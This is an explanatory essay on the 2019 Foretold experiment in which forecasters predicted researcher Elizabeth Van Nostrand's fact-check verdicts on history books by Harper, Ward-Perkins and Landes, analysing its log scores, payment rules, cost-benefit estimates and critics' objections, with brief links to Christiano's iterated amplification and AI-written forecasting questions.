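# Forecasting a researcher's judgments: the Foretold experiment of 2019 and Ought's Rohin Shah competition of 2020

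## The idea and the two trial rounds, August to September 2019

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros, Ozzie Gooen and colleagues tested whether a crowd of forecasters could predict a trusted researcher's conclusions about a set of claims, which would let the researcher check only a sample of them. The researcher, or evaluator, was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger known for fact-checking non-fiction books. The forecasters predicted her verdicts on claims from history books. The research organisation Ought ran a separate project in July 2020 to forecast the judgment of the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

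The team ran three rounds in 2019, each on one book. The first two were trials on books about the fall of Rome, and in both the crowd predicted Van Nostrand's judgments poorly. The third round, in October, was larger and used David Landes's history of industrialisation, *The Unbound Prometheus*.

### A shortage of fact-checkers

Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues (2019), in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, started from a shortage of what they call generalist research, which means judging and combining claims from many fields without being a specialist in them. Organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, expected this to be one of the skills they would need most over the following five years. Few people have a public record of doing it well, and the work is slow. Van Nostrand reported in *Epistemic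 (Spot Check?)* (2019) that thoroughly checking one paragraph of a published paper took her 10 to 20 hours.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand coped by doing epistemic spot checks. She picked a few claims from a book, usually from the opening chapters, investigated them, and assumed that the rest of the book was about as reliable. She described the series as a way to rule out works that were obviously wrong or badly formed before she put much time into them. A check was never a full test of a book's correctness, but it still took her perhaps half the work of reading the part she was verifying.

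In the first trial book, the historian Kyle Harper wrote that no one exceeded the size of Roman merchant ships until the 15th century. Van Nostrand and three of the forecasters searched for the claim online, and it looked confirmed to all four. At the last moment she thought to look up Chinese ships, which had overtaken Roman ones about a century before European ships did. She caught the error only because she already knew how far ahead China was in that period, and catching such errors every time would take far longer than a spot check. This makes it hard to replace her with a crowd, because the background knowledge that makes good checkers scarce is also what a crowd is most likely to lack.

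### Predict everything, check a sample

Gooen had already sketched the remedy in 2018. Suppose an evaluator has a hundred claims to judge and time for ten. Forecasters predict her verdict on all hundred. She then researches ten chosen at random, and the organisers pay the forecasters according to how well they predicted her verdicts on those ten. Nobody knows beforehand which claims will be chosen, so the forecasters have reason to take every one seriously. The other ninety claims each have a crowd estimate, and readers can use the results on the ten to judge how far to trust it. Lagerros and colleagues called this amplification, by which they meant getting more judgments of the evaluator's kind than she has time to make.

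In principle, the organisers can make the checked fraction as small as they like, so that money rather than the evaluator's time becomes the limit. If only one claim in a hundred pays out, each payout has to be larger to keep the same effort worthwhile, and Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues (2019), in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, noted that rewards would have to grow in proportion to the number of claims. They thought the trade-off could still be worthwhile. A crowd that delivers a tenth of the quality at a hundredth of the cost would be useful for initial screening, with the hard questions left for senior people.

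The idea of pairing predictions with random checks came from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their users intend. Christiano's essay *human in the counterfactual loop* describes an autonomous system that, whenever it needs human feedback, asks for it with only a tiny probability, say 0.001%. Whether or not it asks, it predicts the human's reply and acts on the prediction. Because the system can't foresee when it will ask, it has to work out what the human would say if consulted, so a very small amount of human feedback can guide a very large number of decisions.

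The same idea turns up inside iterated amplification, the training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed for tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. A human breaks a question into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer those, and the human assembles the final answer. The model then learns to produce such answers on its own, which makes it a better assistant for the next pass. To save the human's time, the method also trains a second model to predict how the human would split questions and combine answers. (In the 2018 experiments a hand-written algorithm played the human.)

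Lagerros and Gooen's team kept Christiano's prediction and random checks but used people instead of machines. They left out the splitting of questions and the repeated loop, which makes their name for the method a slightly odd fit. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the usual summary of Christiano's scheme, uses "distillation" for learning to guess quickly what a slow process would conclude, and "amplification" for a person getting more done with many assistants. Gooen admitted in the discussion of the first post that he was unsure what the best word was.

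The difference in aim matters more. Lagerros and colleagues wanted a "shovel-ready" method that effective altruists and the related rationality community, which is concerned with reasoning well, could use within a few years. They left the theory to others and named Ought as one group testing it. Ought was working on a similar problem using software. *Predicting Slow Judgments* aimed to train software to predict conclusions that people reach only after long research. Collecting one such conclusion can take five hours, so the project gathered many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and used the quick ones as a noisy guide to the slow ones.

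### Foretold and its scores

The forecasters entered their predictions on Foretold, an open-source website that Gooen had spent much of the year building. Gooen announced its public beta on 16 October 2019, after the Rome rounds had used it. Foretold accepted probability distributions of any shape, while most forecasting tools of the time accepted only a single probability for a yes-or-no event or, at best, a simple range. A forecaster could type "5 to 20", or combine two bell curves into a distribution with two peaks.

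A distribution can be useful even for a claim that is either true or false, because a single probability doesn't show how much more research might change it. Suppose Van Nostrand is 80% confident of two claims. She has read widely about one, and more research would barely change her confidence. She first saw the other ten minutes ago, and a day in the library might leave her at 95% or at 40%. With unlimited time she might settle on the right credence, or degree of confidence, for each claim, but with little time she is unsure what it should be. She can therefore draw a curve over the credences she might hold after more research, with a wider curve meaning that she thinks she has more to learn.

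In the project's vocabulary, the evaluator's prior is her quick estimate before doing the research. Her resolution is the distribution she gives afterwards, and the forecasts are judged against it. The aggregate is the average of the forecasters' distributions on a question.

For the comparison, the team used a version of the log score, which for a yes-or-no question is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, someone who put 70% on a claim that turned out true scores about −0.5, and someone who put 5% on it scores about −4.3. A perfect forecast scores 0. The rough equivalents that Lagerros and colleagues gave for their results fit base 2, although a comment under the companion post uses the natural logarithm. The choice of base affects the units but not the ranking. Scoring one curve against another is more complicated, so the yes-or-no figures are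 only a guide to the size of the scores.

The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Take a forecaster who thinks a claim is 70% likely. An honest report earns, on average,

0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) ≈ −0.88.

If the same forecaster exaggerates to 90%, the average falls to −1.10, and at 99% to about −2.0, because the occasional miss is penalized so heavily. In general, someone who believes p and reports q has an expected score of p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p.

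### Two books about Rome

Both trial books try to explain the collapse of the western Roman Empire. Harper's *The Fate of Rome* attributes it to climate change and disease, while Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome* argues for something closer to military defeat. Van Nostrand ran the rounds with Foretold and Parallel Forecast, another forecasting project. She named both projects again when she announced the final results in *Forecasting Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019).

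She turned claims from Harper's book into questions she could answer with a probability or a percentage, and the forecasters predicted her answers. She then spent about two hours checking the claims, less than usual because of the experiment. Before answering some questions, she read the forecasters' reasoning, but never their numbers, and some of her answers drew on their research. This saved her effort but gave the forecasters a little influence over the answers they were trying to predict.

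The team varied how precisely they worded the questions to find out how much ambiguity was acceptable. Van Nostrand concluded that she had allowed too much. She expected to need only two minutes to judge whether the burden of disease in Roman cities was "very high" even in good times, but she then had to decide what separates "high" from "very high" and whether diseases of malnutrition count. Forecasters had to guess how she would interpret "very high". She answered with a range of 60% to 90% and attributed its width to the question's imprecision.

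A worse case involved population. Harper had written that the Roman Empire's population grew mainly because of high fertility, not because fewer people died. Van Nostrand misread this at least twice and asked forecasters about something close to the reverse, whether periods of growth came from falling death rates. She gave that 80% to 100%, and noticed the mistake only while writing up the results. She argued that both statements can be true, since Harper was explaining the overall level of growth and her question was about its ups and downs. That seems fair as history, but even a perfect prediction of her answer would not have shown a reader whether Harper's claim was right. Any change the evaluator makes to a claim when she turns it into a question carries over into the forecasts.

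Van Nostrand found two flaws in Harper's book, the ships and some loose framing of the population claim, and thought both tolerable. About two months later she spent 17 hours reading and checking it again, compared with fewer than 10 the first time, and ended up trusting it much less. Her main complaint was that Harper's strongest pieces of evidence on climate covered periods that did not line up with one another, and several of them suggested that the good weather should have lasted beyond 150 AD, when Harper says it ended. Her published check had included no questions about climate. It had covered the heavy burden of disease, and there the second check mostly supported Harper. Her verdicts on the sampled claims therefore held up reasonably well, but her verdict on the book did not. Better forecasts of those verdicts would not have helped, because the problem was judging a book by a handful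 of its claims.

In the Ward-Perkins round, as in the Harper one, Van Nostrand answered with distributions instead of calling claims true or false. Each distribution described what she expected to think after ten hours of research, though she spent only 10 to 45 minutes on each question. Some questions were trivial. The search preview showed that the emperor Valerian died a Persian captive, and she put the claim at just under 99%, with a tail for the chance that the story was a lie spread at the time. Others were hard to answer with a quick search. Ward-Perkins's claim that cheap, good, mass-produced goods vanished from Britain after the Romans left rests on original research into pottery, and Van Nostrand had nearly given up on it when a useful article appeared among the search engine's suggestions.

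Her answer on the pottery also shows how imprecise the forecasters' target was. She multiplied three ranges, 95–99%, 85–95% and 80–95%, and reported the product as 64% to 93%, but the upper ends multiply to 89%. A forecaster who reasoned exactly as she did but multiplied correctly would have drawn a different curve, though a few points hardly matter to the history. Another question asked how likely she was to recommend the book to an interested friend the next day, 31 August. She said 91% to 99%, after allowing for the chance that she would forget about it.

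The forecasters also predicted her answers to claims she never checked, which is the purpose of the scheme. The crowd's answer ran from 31.6% to 94% on whether new coins all but stopped reaching Britain at the start of the fifth century, and from about 5% to 51% on whether the Germanic tribes who took over Gaul in the 400s reported to the emperor. The answer about Gaul leans towards no, but the one about coins would be little help to a reader deciding whether to believe Ward-Perkins.

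When Van Nostrand published these figures, she said that the predictions had not been very accurate so far, and that whether they did more good than harm depended on how one weighted the questions. In December, Lagerros and colleagues called the aggregate from both rounds "quite poor" at predicting her evaluations. They had run the two rounds to catch easy mistakes and learn the set-up, and the forecasters had put in only about a tenth of the effort that went into the third round. This low effort may well explain most of the failure. The loose wording must have hurt too, but it is impossible to tell from the two trial rounds how much of the error came from each.

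## The main experiment, October to December 2019: design and accuracy

For the third round, Van Nostrand took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, in which Landes tries to explain why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did. Nineteen forecasters predicted what she would conclude about each claim, and this time the average of their predictions came fairly close. The average was far more accurate than her own quick guesses, and more accurate than the predictions of a second group of forecasters the team hired online.

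Lagerros and colleagues published the results in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* in December 2019. They called the round an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment, because they tested several ideas at once and made some decisions as they went. They put all the data online to guard against selective reporting.

### From claim to verdict

Van Nostrand read the book, entered the ten claims on Foretold as questions, and added an eleventh question about the reliability of the book as a whole. One claim was that the legal climate in pre-industrial Britain favoured industrialisation more than that on the Continent. Another question asked for the average French wage before the Industrial Revolution as a percentage of the British one. She rated each claim's importance to Landes's thesis from 1 to 10. The team weighted the forecasters' rewards by these ratings to see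 whether people would work harder on the more important claims.

She then spent three minutes on each claim recording her prior. The forecasters had a few weeks to predict the curve she would draw after about 45 minutes of research. The team called them network-adjacent forecasters and recruited them from a mailing list it had built through effective altruism events and other forecasting platforms. Some were about as good as superforecasters, the top performers in forecasting tournaments. Others had less forecasting experience but were good with numbers.

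As in the Ward-Perkins round, the forecasters were predicting Van Nostrand's curve, which described what she expected to think after ten hours. They had to guess both what she would find and how unsure she would still be. A forecaster who correctly expected her to side with Landes on British law could still score badly by drawing a much narrower curve than hers.

Forecasters also wrote comments explaining their reasoning. On the legal claim, one forecaster thought Landes was more likely right than wrong, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution of 1688 had curbed the arbitrary power of the monarch and gentry and strengthened the merchants, which probably made the government friendlier to trade. The team wanted Van Nostrand to benefit from this research without seeing the forecaster's opinion, so they cut the opening judgment and the conclusion about government and left only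 the history. That history still suggests that Landes was right, so the cuts can't have removed all of the forecaster's influence on her.

Van Nostrand chose which claims to judge by numbering them and using Google's random number generator to pick eight. She had six hours, an average of 45 minutes per claim, and divided the time as she saw fit. She spent little time on questions whose answers quickly became obvious. She wrote that she stopped work on several claims after an hour, while still very uncertain, because narrowing her estimate would have taken much longer.

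After settling on her answers, she read the full comments and the forecasts and could revise her answers, but she didn't change any. This is mildly reassuring, although it could mean either that the forecasts contained nothing new or that she trusted her own research more.

### The random draw and the size of the prizes

With many more claims, the random draw keeps forecasters working on all of them only if the prizes grow too.

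Suppose a good forecast earns $10 on each claim she judges. If she judges all ten claims, a good forecaster can expect $10 per claim. If there are a hundred claims and she still judges only ten, each has a one-in-ten chance of counting, so the expected reward falls to $1 per claim and forecasters have less incentive to work carefully. To bring it back to $10, the organisers have to raise the prize to $100 per judged claim. In general, if she judges k of N claims and the prize is R, the expected reward per claim is kR/N.

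The prize money per good forecaster therefore rises tenfold, from $100 to $1,000. Larger and rarer prizes also make a forecaster's earnings depend more on luck, which may discourage some people.

The case for scaling up depends on whether people still work carefully on a claim that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying out, and the 2019 round barely tested this. Eight of the ten claims were judged, so each had an 80% chance of counting, and a prize only 25% larger would have offset the risk that a claim wasn't judged.

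### Paying forecasters to beat the crowd

Each network-adjacent forecaster received a fixed fee and could earn a larger bonus based on how far their forecasts outscored the aggregate, so copying the aggregate would earn no bonus.

Suppose the crowd gives a 50% chance of "yes" on a yes-or-no question, and a forecaster gives 70%. With natural logarithms, the forecaster beats the crowd by ln(0.7) − ln(0.5) ≈ 0.34 if the answer is yes, and trails it by ln(0.5) − ln(0.3) ≈ 0.51 if the answer is no. A forecaster who believes 70% expects to gain 0.7 × 0.34 − 0.3 × 0.51 ≈ 0.08. Forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting what they believe when the crowd's score is subtracted, as long as their own reports have little effect on the crowd's average.

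In the discussion under *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Lagerros pointed out that a small change turns this scheme into a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. The change is to pay each forecaster the difference between their own score and the score of the previous forecaster. The equivalent market has no human sellers. An automated market maker sells the shares at prices set by a formula. If traders have bought x₁ shares in the first outcome, x₂ in the second and so on, the total they have paid rises and falls with

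C(x) = b ln(e^(x₁/b) + e^(x₂/b) + …),

where b controls how much trading it takes to move the price. The price of the next sliver of a share in outcome i is the slope of C in that direction:

pᵢ = e^(xᵢ/b) / (e^(x₁/b) + e^(x₂/b) + …).

These prices always add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the price and multiplying by b gives b ln(pᵢ) = xᵢ − C(x). The left-hand side is the log score multiplied by b, and the right-hand side is what the shares pay if outcome i happens, minus their cost. A trader who moves the price therefore earns b times the change in the log score.

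If b is 1 and no shares have been sold, "yes" and "no" shares each cost 50 cents. A trader who thinks "yes" is 70% likely buys about 0.85 "yes" shares for $0.51, which raises the price to 70 cents. If the event happens, the shares pay $0.85, for a profit of $0.34. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $0.51. The forecaster in the earlier example gained or lost the same amounts against the crowd. The equivalence is only approximate for the 2019 round, because the team compared forecasters with the crowd's average rather than with the previous forecaster.

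The forecasters also risked none of their own money, unlike traders. A commenter objected that this encouraged extreme predictions, which would sometimes win a lot and never lose anything. Gooen replied that the log score is a proper scoring rule, so overconfidence lowers expected earnings. But that holds only if losses reduce the forecaster's pay. Suppose the bonus can't fall below zero, and a forecaster who agrees with the crowd's 50% reports 99% anyway. Half the time the forecaster gains 0.68 and otherwise loses nothing, while reporting 50% would always earn zero. Deducting losses from the fixed fee would solve the problem only until the fee ran out.

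Gooen accepted that an open platform with larger prizes would need more safeguards. In this round, the team trusted the participants and could exclude anyone who abused the rules, and Gooen thought the top earners had generally submitted thoughtful forecasts. The rule turned out to be too harsh, and the team doubled the payments after seeing the results, which was too late to affect how hard anyone had worked.

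The rule also discouraged forecasters from sharing information, because posting a useful source improved everyone else's forecasts and made the aggregate harder to beat. Several participants still wrote detailed comments, perhaps because they knew Van Nostrand would read them, but they explained their own reasoning and did not discuss the questions with one another.

### How close the forecasts came

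The network-adjacent group's aggregate had an average log score of about −0.5 against Van Nostrand's resolutions. Her own priors and the crowdworkers, who were hired online, both scored about −4.

To give a feel for these numbers, Lagerros and colleagues compared −0.5 to being 70% confident of something that then happens, and −4 to giving about 5% to something that then happens. The table shows why these comparisons point to base 2:

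| Average log score | Probability in base 2 | Probability with natural logarithms | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 70% |
| −4 | 0.06 | 0.02 | about 5% |

Lagerros, however, wrote in the comments that the experiment used the natural logarithm, ln(p). Either the team calculated the published scores in a different base, or one of the two descriptions is imprecise. If the scores are in natural logarithms, both comparisons overstate accuracy, and the network-adjacent result is closer to 61% confidence than 70%.

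The yes-or-no comparison also doesn't show how closely a forecast matches a whole curve. Suppose Van Nostrand's final curve is flat between 60% and 80% and zero elsewhere. One standard score divides the forecast's height by the height of her curve and averages the base-2 logarithm of that ratio across the range. A perfect match scores 0. A forecast that spreads 70% of its weight evenly across the range scores about −0.5, and one that spreads only 6% evenly there scores about −4.

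A forecaster who knows nothing could draw a flat line from 0% to 100%. One-fifth of the line's weight falls between 60% and 80%, so it scores −2.3, much better than −4. A flat line would score as low as −4 only if Van Nostrand's final curve covered about six percentage points. Most of her curves were probably wider than that, because she was still very unsure about several claims when she stopped. If Foretold's version of the score worked in roughly this way, a flat line would probably have beaten both her priors and the crowdworkers.

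A score of −4 therefore suggests that the curves were too narrow and in the wrong place, more than that the forecasters knew little economic history. In a note on practical lessons, Lagerros and colleagues similarly wrote that mixing the forecasts with a flat distribution would have improved them. Much of the gap between −4 and −0.5 may come from the network-adjacent forecasters expressing uncertainty better. But −0.5 is still a good score compared with a flat forecast, which would do that well only if Van Nostrand's curve covered about 70% of the scale. Unless she ended up almost that unsure about everything, the forecasters had correctly predicted something about her conclusions.

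Most of the forecasters' improvement on her priors came from the first two predictions on each question. The team suggested three possible reasons, which can't be separated using this round's results. The first person to answer most questions was also one of the best forecasters in the group. Averaging even two or three curves gives a wider one, which may have captured most of the benefit of showing more doubt. Later forecasters could also see the current aggregate and may have stayed too close to it.

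The priors were also a fairly weak baseline. Van Nostrand had spent three minutes on each, while the team estimated from a survey that a forecaster spent about 30 minutes on a claim. A fairer test of whether the crowd added anything would compare it with one competent person who spent half an hour on each claim.

### The comparison with crowdworkers

After the main run finished, the team added an unplanned comparison group of people hired through Positly, an online platform for small paid tasks. These crowdworkers had no known forecasting experience, and they predicted Van Nostrand's answers in a slightly modified version of the same exercise.

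The network-adjacent forecasters scored higher than the other group on all eight judged claims. If each claim had been a coin toss between the groups, one or the other would win all eight only about once in 128 tries. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the team's plot of average scores suggests, in which the two groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for some 80% to 90% of the round. Those intervals are wide partly because some questions were harder than others, and both groups found the same ones hard. Comparing the groups question by question removes that variation.

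The reason the network-adjacent forecasters did better is much less clear. They put in more effort. They also knew that Van Nostrand had written the questions and would judge them, and they could consult more than ten evaluations of books and papers that she had published. The crowdworkers didn't know who the judge was, which is a serious handicap when predicting a particular person's opinion.

The crowdworkers also drew simpler curves. Foretold users could combine several distributions to put most of the weight on a best guess and leave some everywhere else, but none of the crowdworkers did. Lagerros and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the task and the limited time that the crowdworkers' pay allowed. Without some weight elsewhere, a confident forecast that misses gets a very poor log score, and a few such misses could account for much of the −4.

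The crowdworkers' pay may have made this worse. They earned about $15 an hour, and the best three received a $35 bonus. Witkowski and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most real forecasting contests rank people instead of paying them according to a proper scoring rule. When only the top three win a bonus, finishing last pays the same as finishing fourth, so it can make sense to gamble on a narrow curve. The $35 bonus may have been too small for many people to think this through, but it gave them no reason to be cautious.

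The crowdworkers slightly improved on Van Nostrand's priors in average log score, but they gave less probability to the mean of her final curve than her priors had. The team thought averaging many people's curves might have improved the score by adding some useful uncertainty, even though the crowdworkers were worse at locating the answer.

A commenter suggested that the network-adjacent forecasters might also have shared some of Van Nostrand's biases. If people around effective altruism tend to distrust the conventional view on certain topics, and she does too, they will predict her well even where she is wrong. The commenter gave this only as an example and doubted that it explained much of the gap. In reply, Gooen claimed only that the method could help people deliberate, not that it had brought them much closer to the truth.

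The groups differed in too many ways for the comparison to show that forecasting experience caused the difference in their results. In a fair test, both groups would be told who the judge was and paid under the same rule.

### Whether Van Nostrand agreed with herself

Predicting an evaluator's judgments is of little use if they are unstable, so Van Nostrand checked the consistency of hers. She picked two of the eight judged claims at random and spent three more hours on each. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and drew new curves. Lagerros and colleagues reported that she appeared "highly consistent and reliable".

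Van Nostrand was less impressed with the test. She wrote that, by bad luck, she had drawn the two questions that gained the least from extra time. Both were strictly factual and had limited material to read, so three more hours were unlikely to change her answers much. Most of the 28 possible pairs would have been more informative. The main risk was in the claims she had abandoned after an hour while still very unsure.

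Rereading her notes on the other six tested only whether she turned the same evidence into the same numbers twice. That consistency matters because forecasters cannot predict an evaluator who draws a different curve every week. The rereading gives little evidence about whether more research would change her mind, as it had with Harper's book.

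## What the forecasts cost, and the lessons and objections

Lagerros and colleagues ran the third round to find out whether a crowd could predict Van Nostrand's judgments at all, and they didn't design it to be cheap. By their later estimate, the network-adjacent forecasters cost about 20% more than asking her directly, and they provided somewhat less information.

### The benefit-cost ratio

The team combined the two estimates into a benefit-cost ratio:

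benefit-cost ratio = (forecasters' information gain as a share of hers) ÷ (forecasters' cost as a share of hers).

If the ratio is above 100%, money spent on forecasters buys more information than the same money spent on Van Nostrand. In *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Lagerros and colleagues gave the network-adjacent group's ratio as 73% in one place and 72% in another. The group's costs were 120% of hers, so either figure implies that these forecasters supplied about 87% as much information as she did.

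To measure information, the team treated the mean of her final curve as the true answer to each question. They then compared the heights of three curves at that point: her three-minute prior (p), the forecasters' aggregate (a) and her own final curve (r). On a single question, the forecasters' share of the gain is

(log a − log p) / (log r − log p),

and questions that she had rated as more important counted for more. Suppose her final curve is four times as high as her prior at the answer, and the aggregate is 3.3 times as high. The share is then log 3.3 / log 4, or 86%. The base of the logarithm cancels out, so it doesn't matter here which one the team used.

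The average log scores give almost the same figure. The rise from −4 to −0.5 covers 3.5 of the 4 points between her priors and a perfect score, or 87.5%. The close agreement is partly luck, because those scores compare whole curves rather than heights at a single point.

The 87% overstates the forecasters' contribution because her priors were so poor. By this measure, a flat line from 0% to 100%, which scores about −2.3 against a curve 20 percentage points wide, would have supplied 42% of her information. Measured from the flat line instead of her priors, the forecasters' share falls to 78%, or to 50% if her curves typically covered half the scale. The benefit-cost ratio would then be about 0.65 or 0.4, respectively.

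A commenter pointed out a mismatch between this measure and the forecasters' task. The team paid them to match Van Nostrand's whole curve, including her uncertainty, but the cost calculation uses only the mean. A forecaster who matched her uncertainty perfectly would count for less than one who drew a tall spike in the right place. Gooen agreed that the distinction was confusing. He argued that she and the forecasters were both estimating the correct value, so the calculation should compare how well each of them did. But it uses her own mean as the correct value, so her error is always zero.

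The crowdworkers' gain was negative because their aggregate gave the answer less probability than her prior did. A reader who replaced her quick guesses with theirs would have ended up further from her conclusions. Another commenter objected that information can't have negative value, because anyone who knows a source is reliably wrong can adjust in the opposite direction. Gooen doubted that the crowdworkers had been wrong consistently enough for that to help much. A reader who knew how badly they had done could still ignore them and lose only the money spent on their forecasts.

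### Nineteen forecasters against one researcher

The 120% figure is harder to check. Lagerros and colleagues based it on a survey of participants after the round. They tried to count the value of each person's time, including the good that person might otherwise have done with it. They left out the hours their own team spent designing and running the round. Those hours may have been substantial because the method was so new, but later rounds would not need all of that work again.

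At 30 minutes each, all 19 forecasters would together spend 9.5 hours on a claim against Van Nostrand's 45 minutes, or nearly 13 times as long. For this to cost only 20% more than asking her, an hour of a forecaster's time would have to be worth less than a tenth of an hour of hers. Smaller numbers of forecasters per claim would imply a smaller gap:

| Forecasters per claim | Total time per claim | Value of a forecaster's hour, as a share of hers, if the cost is 120% |
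|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9.5 hours | 9% |
| 10 | 5 hours | 18% |
| 5 | 2.5 hours | 36% |
| 2 | 1 hour | 90% |

The team described the 120% as the cost of asking "this group of 19 forecasters", which suggests that the first row applies. But Gooen wrote in the comments that Van Nostrand's time was "rather inexpensive" compared with that of people the method might serve later, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gap. Perhaps far fewer than 19 people forecast a typical claim. Neither write-up gives the number of forecasts per claim or the hourly values behind the estimate, so readers can't confirm the 120% from them.

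The true cost could also be lower. Van Nostrand said informally that the forecasters' research had saved her between 0 and 60 minutes per question. If the saving averaged 30 minutes, she would have needed about 75 minutes per claim without their help. The forecasts would then have cost 72% as much as her unaided work, and the benefit-cost ratio would rise to about 1.2. She didn't keep the notes needed to work out an average, so the 30-minute figure is only a possibility.

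One reader wondered whether the forecasters were any easier to replace than she was. If they were generalist researchers too, asking several of them to each spend about as long on a claim as she did seems an odd way to address a shortage of such people. A member of the team replied that what people would otherwise do with their time matters more than the number of minutes, and that it was useful to learn that others could do her work at all. That is a fair defence of a first trial, but it supports using the method only if the forecasters' time is less valuable than hers. Forecasters can also work in parallel, so even with a ratio below 1, the method might suit someone who needs hundreds of claims judged quickly.

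### Whether a smaller crowd would do

The obvious way to cut costs is to use fewer forecasters, since most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. Later predictions added little, even though the team measured each one by how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score it closed, so that late improvements wouldn't look trivial. On this measure, going from 50% to 90% confidence in something that then happens closes about 85% of the distance to a perfect log score. Going from 90% to 99% closes about 90% of what is left, although it adds far fewer points.

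If all 19 people forecast every claim at equal cost, three of them would cost about 19% of what Van Nostrand did. They would break even if they supplied about 19% as much information as she did.

The team's three explanations for why the early forecasts helped so much lead to different advice, including on whether any three people would be enough. If the first person to answer happened to be one of the best, three people picked at random would do worse. If the benefit came from averaging a few curves into a wider one, mixing in a flat distribution would provide some of it for free. If later forecasters stayed too close to the aggregate on their screens, hiding it might make a larger crowd worth paying for. Averaging random sets of three forecasts from the published data would help test the first explanation, but testing the last one requires a new round of forecasting.

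Data from Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, don't settle the right number of forecasters either. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* compares questions by how many people forecast them, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Crowds of 2 to 7 averaged 0.216 and crowds of 12 to 15 averaged 0.189, but crowds of 64 to 90 did worse than both, at 0.226. The clearest improvements came at about 12 forecasters and above 90. The two smallest groups had only ten questions each, and questions that attract more forecasters may also be easier or harder.

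### Hiring researchers instead

A commenter asked why someone with a hundred questions shouldn't just hire ten people, give them ten questions each, and pay them according to how good their research looks. Judging research is usually much easier than doing it. The employer can also reward a clear explanation, or an employee who shows that the employer is biased. But under the forecasting scheme, someone who thinks Van Nostrand is about to make a mistake earns the most by predicting it.

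The same commenter doubted that the scheme would draw out much private knowledge. Forecasters gain from what they know only if other forecasters don't know it and Van Nostrand will find it in her research. If she won't find it, acting on it lowers their score, and if it is easy to find, they have no advantage over anyone else. In 2019, forecasters could put the evidence in a comment for her to read, but then they were influencing the answer they were trying to predict.

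Gooen replied that forecasters can see the current aggregate, learn from one another and compete. Because everyone answers in the same format, organisers can also keep statistics on accuracy and gradually improve the system. Lagerros and colleagues had made a similar point, that software can average a hundred predictions at once, while someone has to read twenty research documents. Gooen conceded that ordinary research is more flexible and that online forecasting would be relatively expensive in the short term.

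The commenter has the better argument on the 2019 figures. If 19 people each spent half an hour on each of ten claims, they used 95 hours. In that time, they could have researched about 127 claims for 45 minutes each. Some of that research would have been worse than Van Nostrand's, and someone would have had to grade it. But the team never compared these two uses of time, and that comparison matters most to anyone deciding how to spend a research budget.

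### Bias, comments and competition

The team considered asking forecasters in future rounds both what Van Nostrand would conclude and what they believed themselves, which could guard against biases they share with her. Someone who predicts her accurately and still disagrees may know something she doesn't, so organisers could give that person's own view more weight. A commenter pointed out that people who disagree out of group loyalty or because they reason badly may also understand the other side perfectly well. Gooen then called accurate prediction combined with disagreement only minor evidence that someone was worth listening to.

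The team also considered using several evaluators, or scoring evaluators on how well they predict what they will think after more research. The second idea would have been a useful check on the first verdict on Harper's book, which Van Nostrand overturned after 17 more hours of work.

Because she could read the forecasters' comments, a misleading source could also persuade them and then her, making the forecasts look accurate. To measure this effect, Lagerros and colleagues proposed a round on questions with known answers, with the comments hidden from the evaluator. Hiding the comments permanently would also lose whatever time they saved her.

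Because the payment rule discouraged sharing, the team wanted to pay for useful comments. One idea was to show each comment to a random half of the forecasters and reward its writer if that half became more accurate. With 19 people, though, one very good forecaster in either half could easily outweigh a comment's effect. Organisers could instead release comments one at a time and watch how the aggregate changed, or let forecasters vote on them and give more weight to voters with good records. Voting would work with a small group, but it measures what forecasters like, which may not be what improves their forecasts.

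### Which questions to ask, and who writes them

A crowd that is usually accurate may still be of little use if it misses the cases that matter most. Lagerros and colleagues imagined a venture capitalist whose crowd predicts "no investment" for every startup. The crowd is right 99 times out of 100 but misses the one deal that earns most of the money. A good average score can hide this, since a crowd that gave every startup a 1% chance would average about −0.08 on a base-2 log score, where a perfect score is 0.

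Gooen suggested choosing questions by how much progress forecasters could make, how likely the answers were to change an important decision, and whether the work might do harm. In the Landes round, accuracy did not correlate with Van Nostrand's importance ratings, although eight claims are too few to show much. The more important claims paid more, but forecasters cared more about which questions were interesting than about the payout.

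Van Nostrand later complained that Landes made big claims about law and science without supporting them in the parts of the book she had read. When she investigated, she found that scholars disagreed about whether Britain's patent protections were strong or weak. Much of the book's argument depends on claims like these, and 45 minutes of research was unlikely to settle them.

Someone also has to turn claims into questions. Colleagues can rely on shared context to interpret a loosely worded question, but a large crowd of strangers needs precise wording, and the team thought this work might be very costly. Language models have since made it much cheaper for some kinds of question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that search the web and write forecasting questions. One agent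 reads a text such as a news article and proposes up to seven rough questions. Another adds exact rules for deciding the answer, and others check the result for quality and ambiguity and test whether an agent could later look up the answer.

The system produced 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499. Other agents looked up the answers after the questions closed. An expert checked 100 of the questions and found three with no valid answer and four mistakes by the agents, including two failures to notice that a question was invalid. Bosse and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the system's questions were unusable, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. Even with AI help, the expert needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question, so resolving the whole set that way would have taken about 325 hours.

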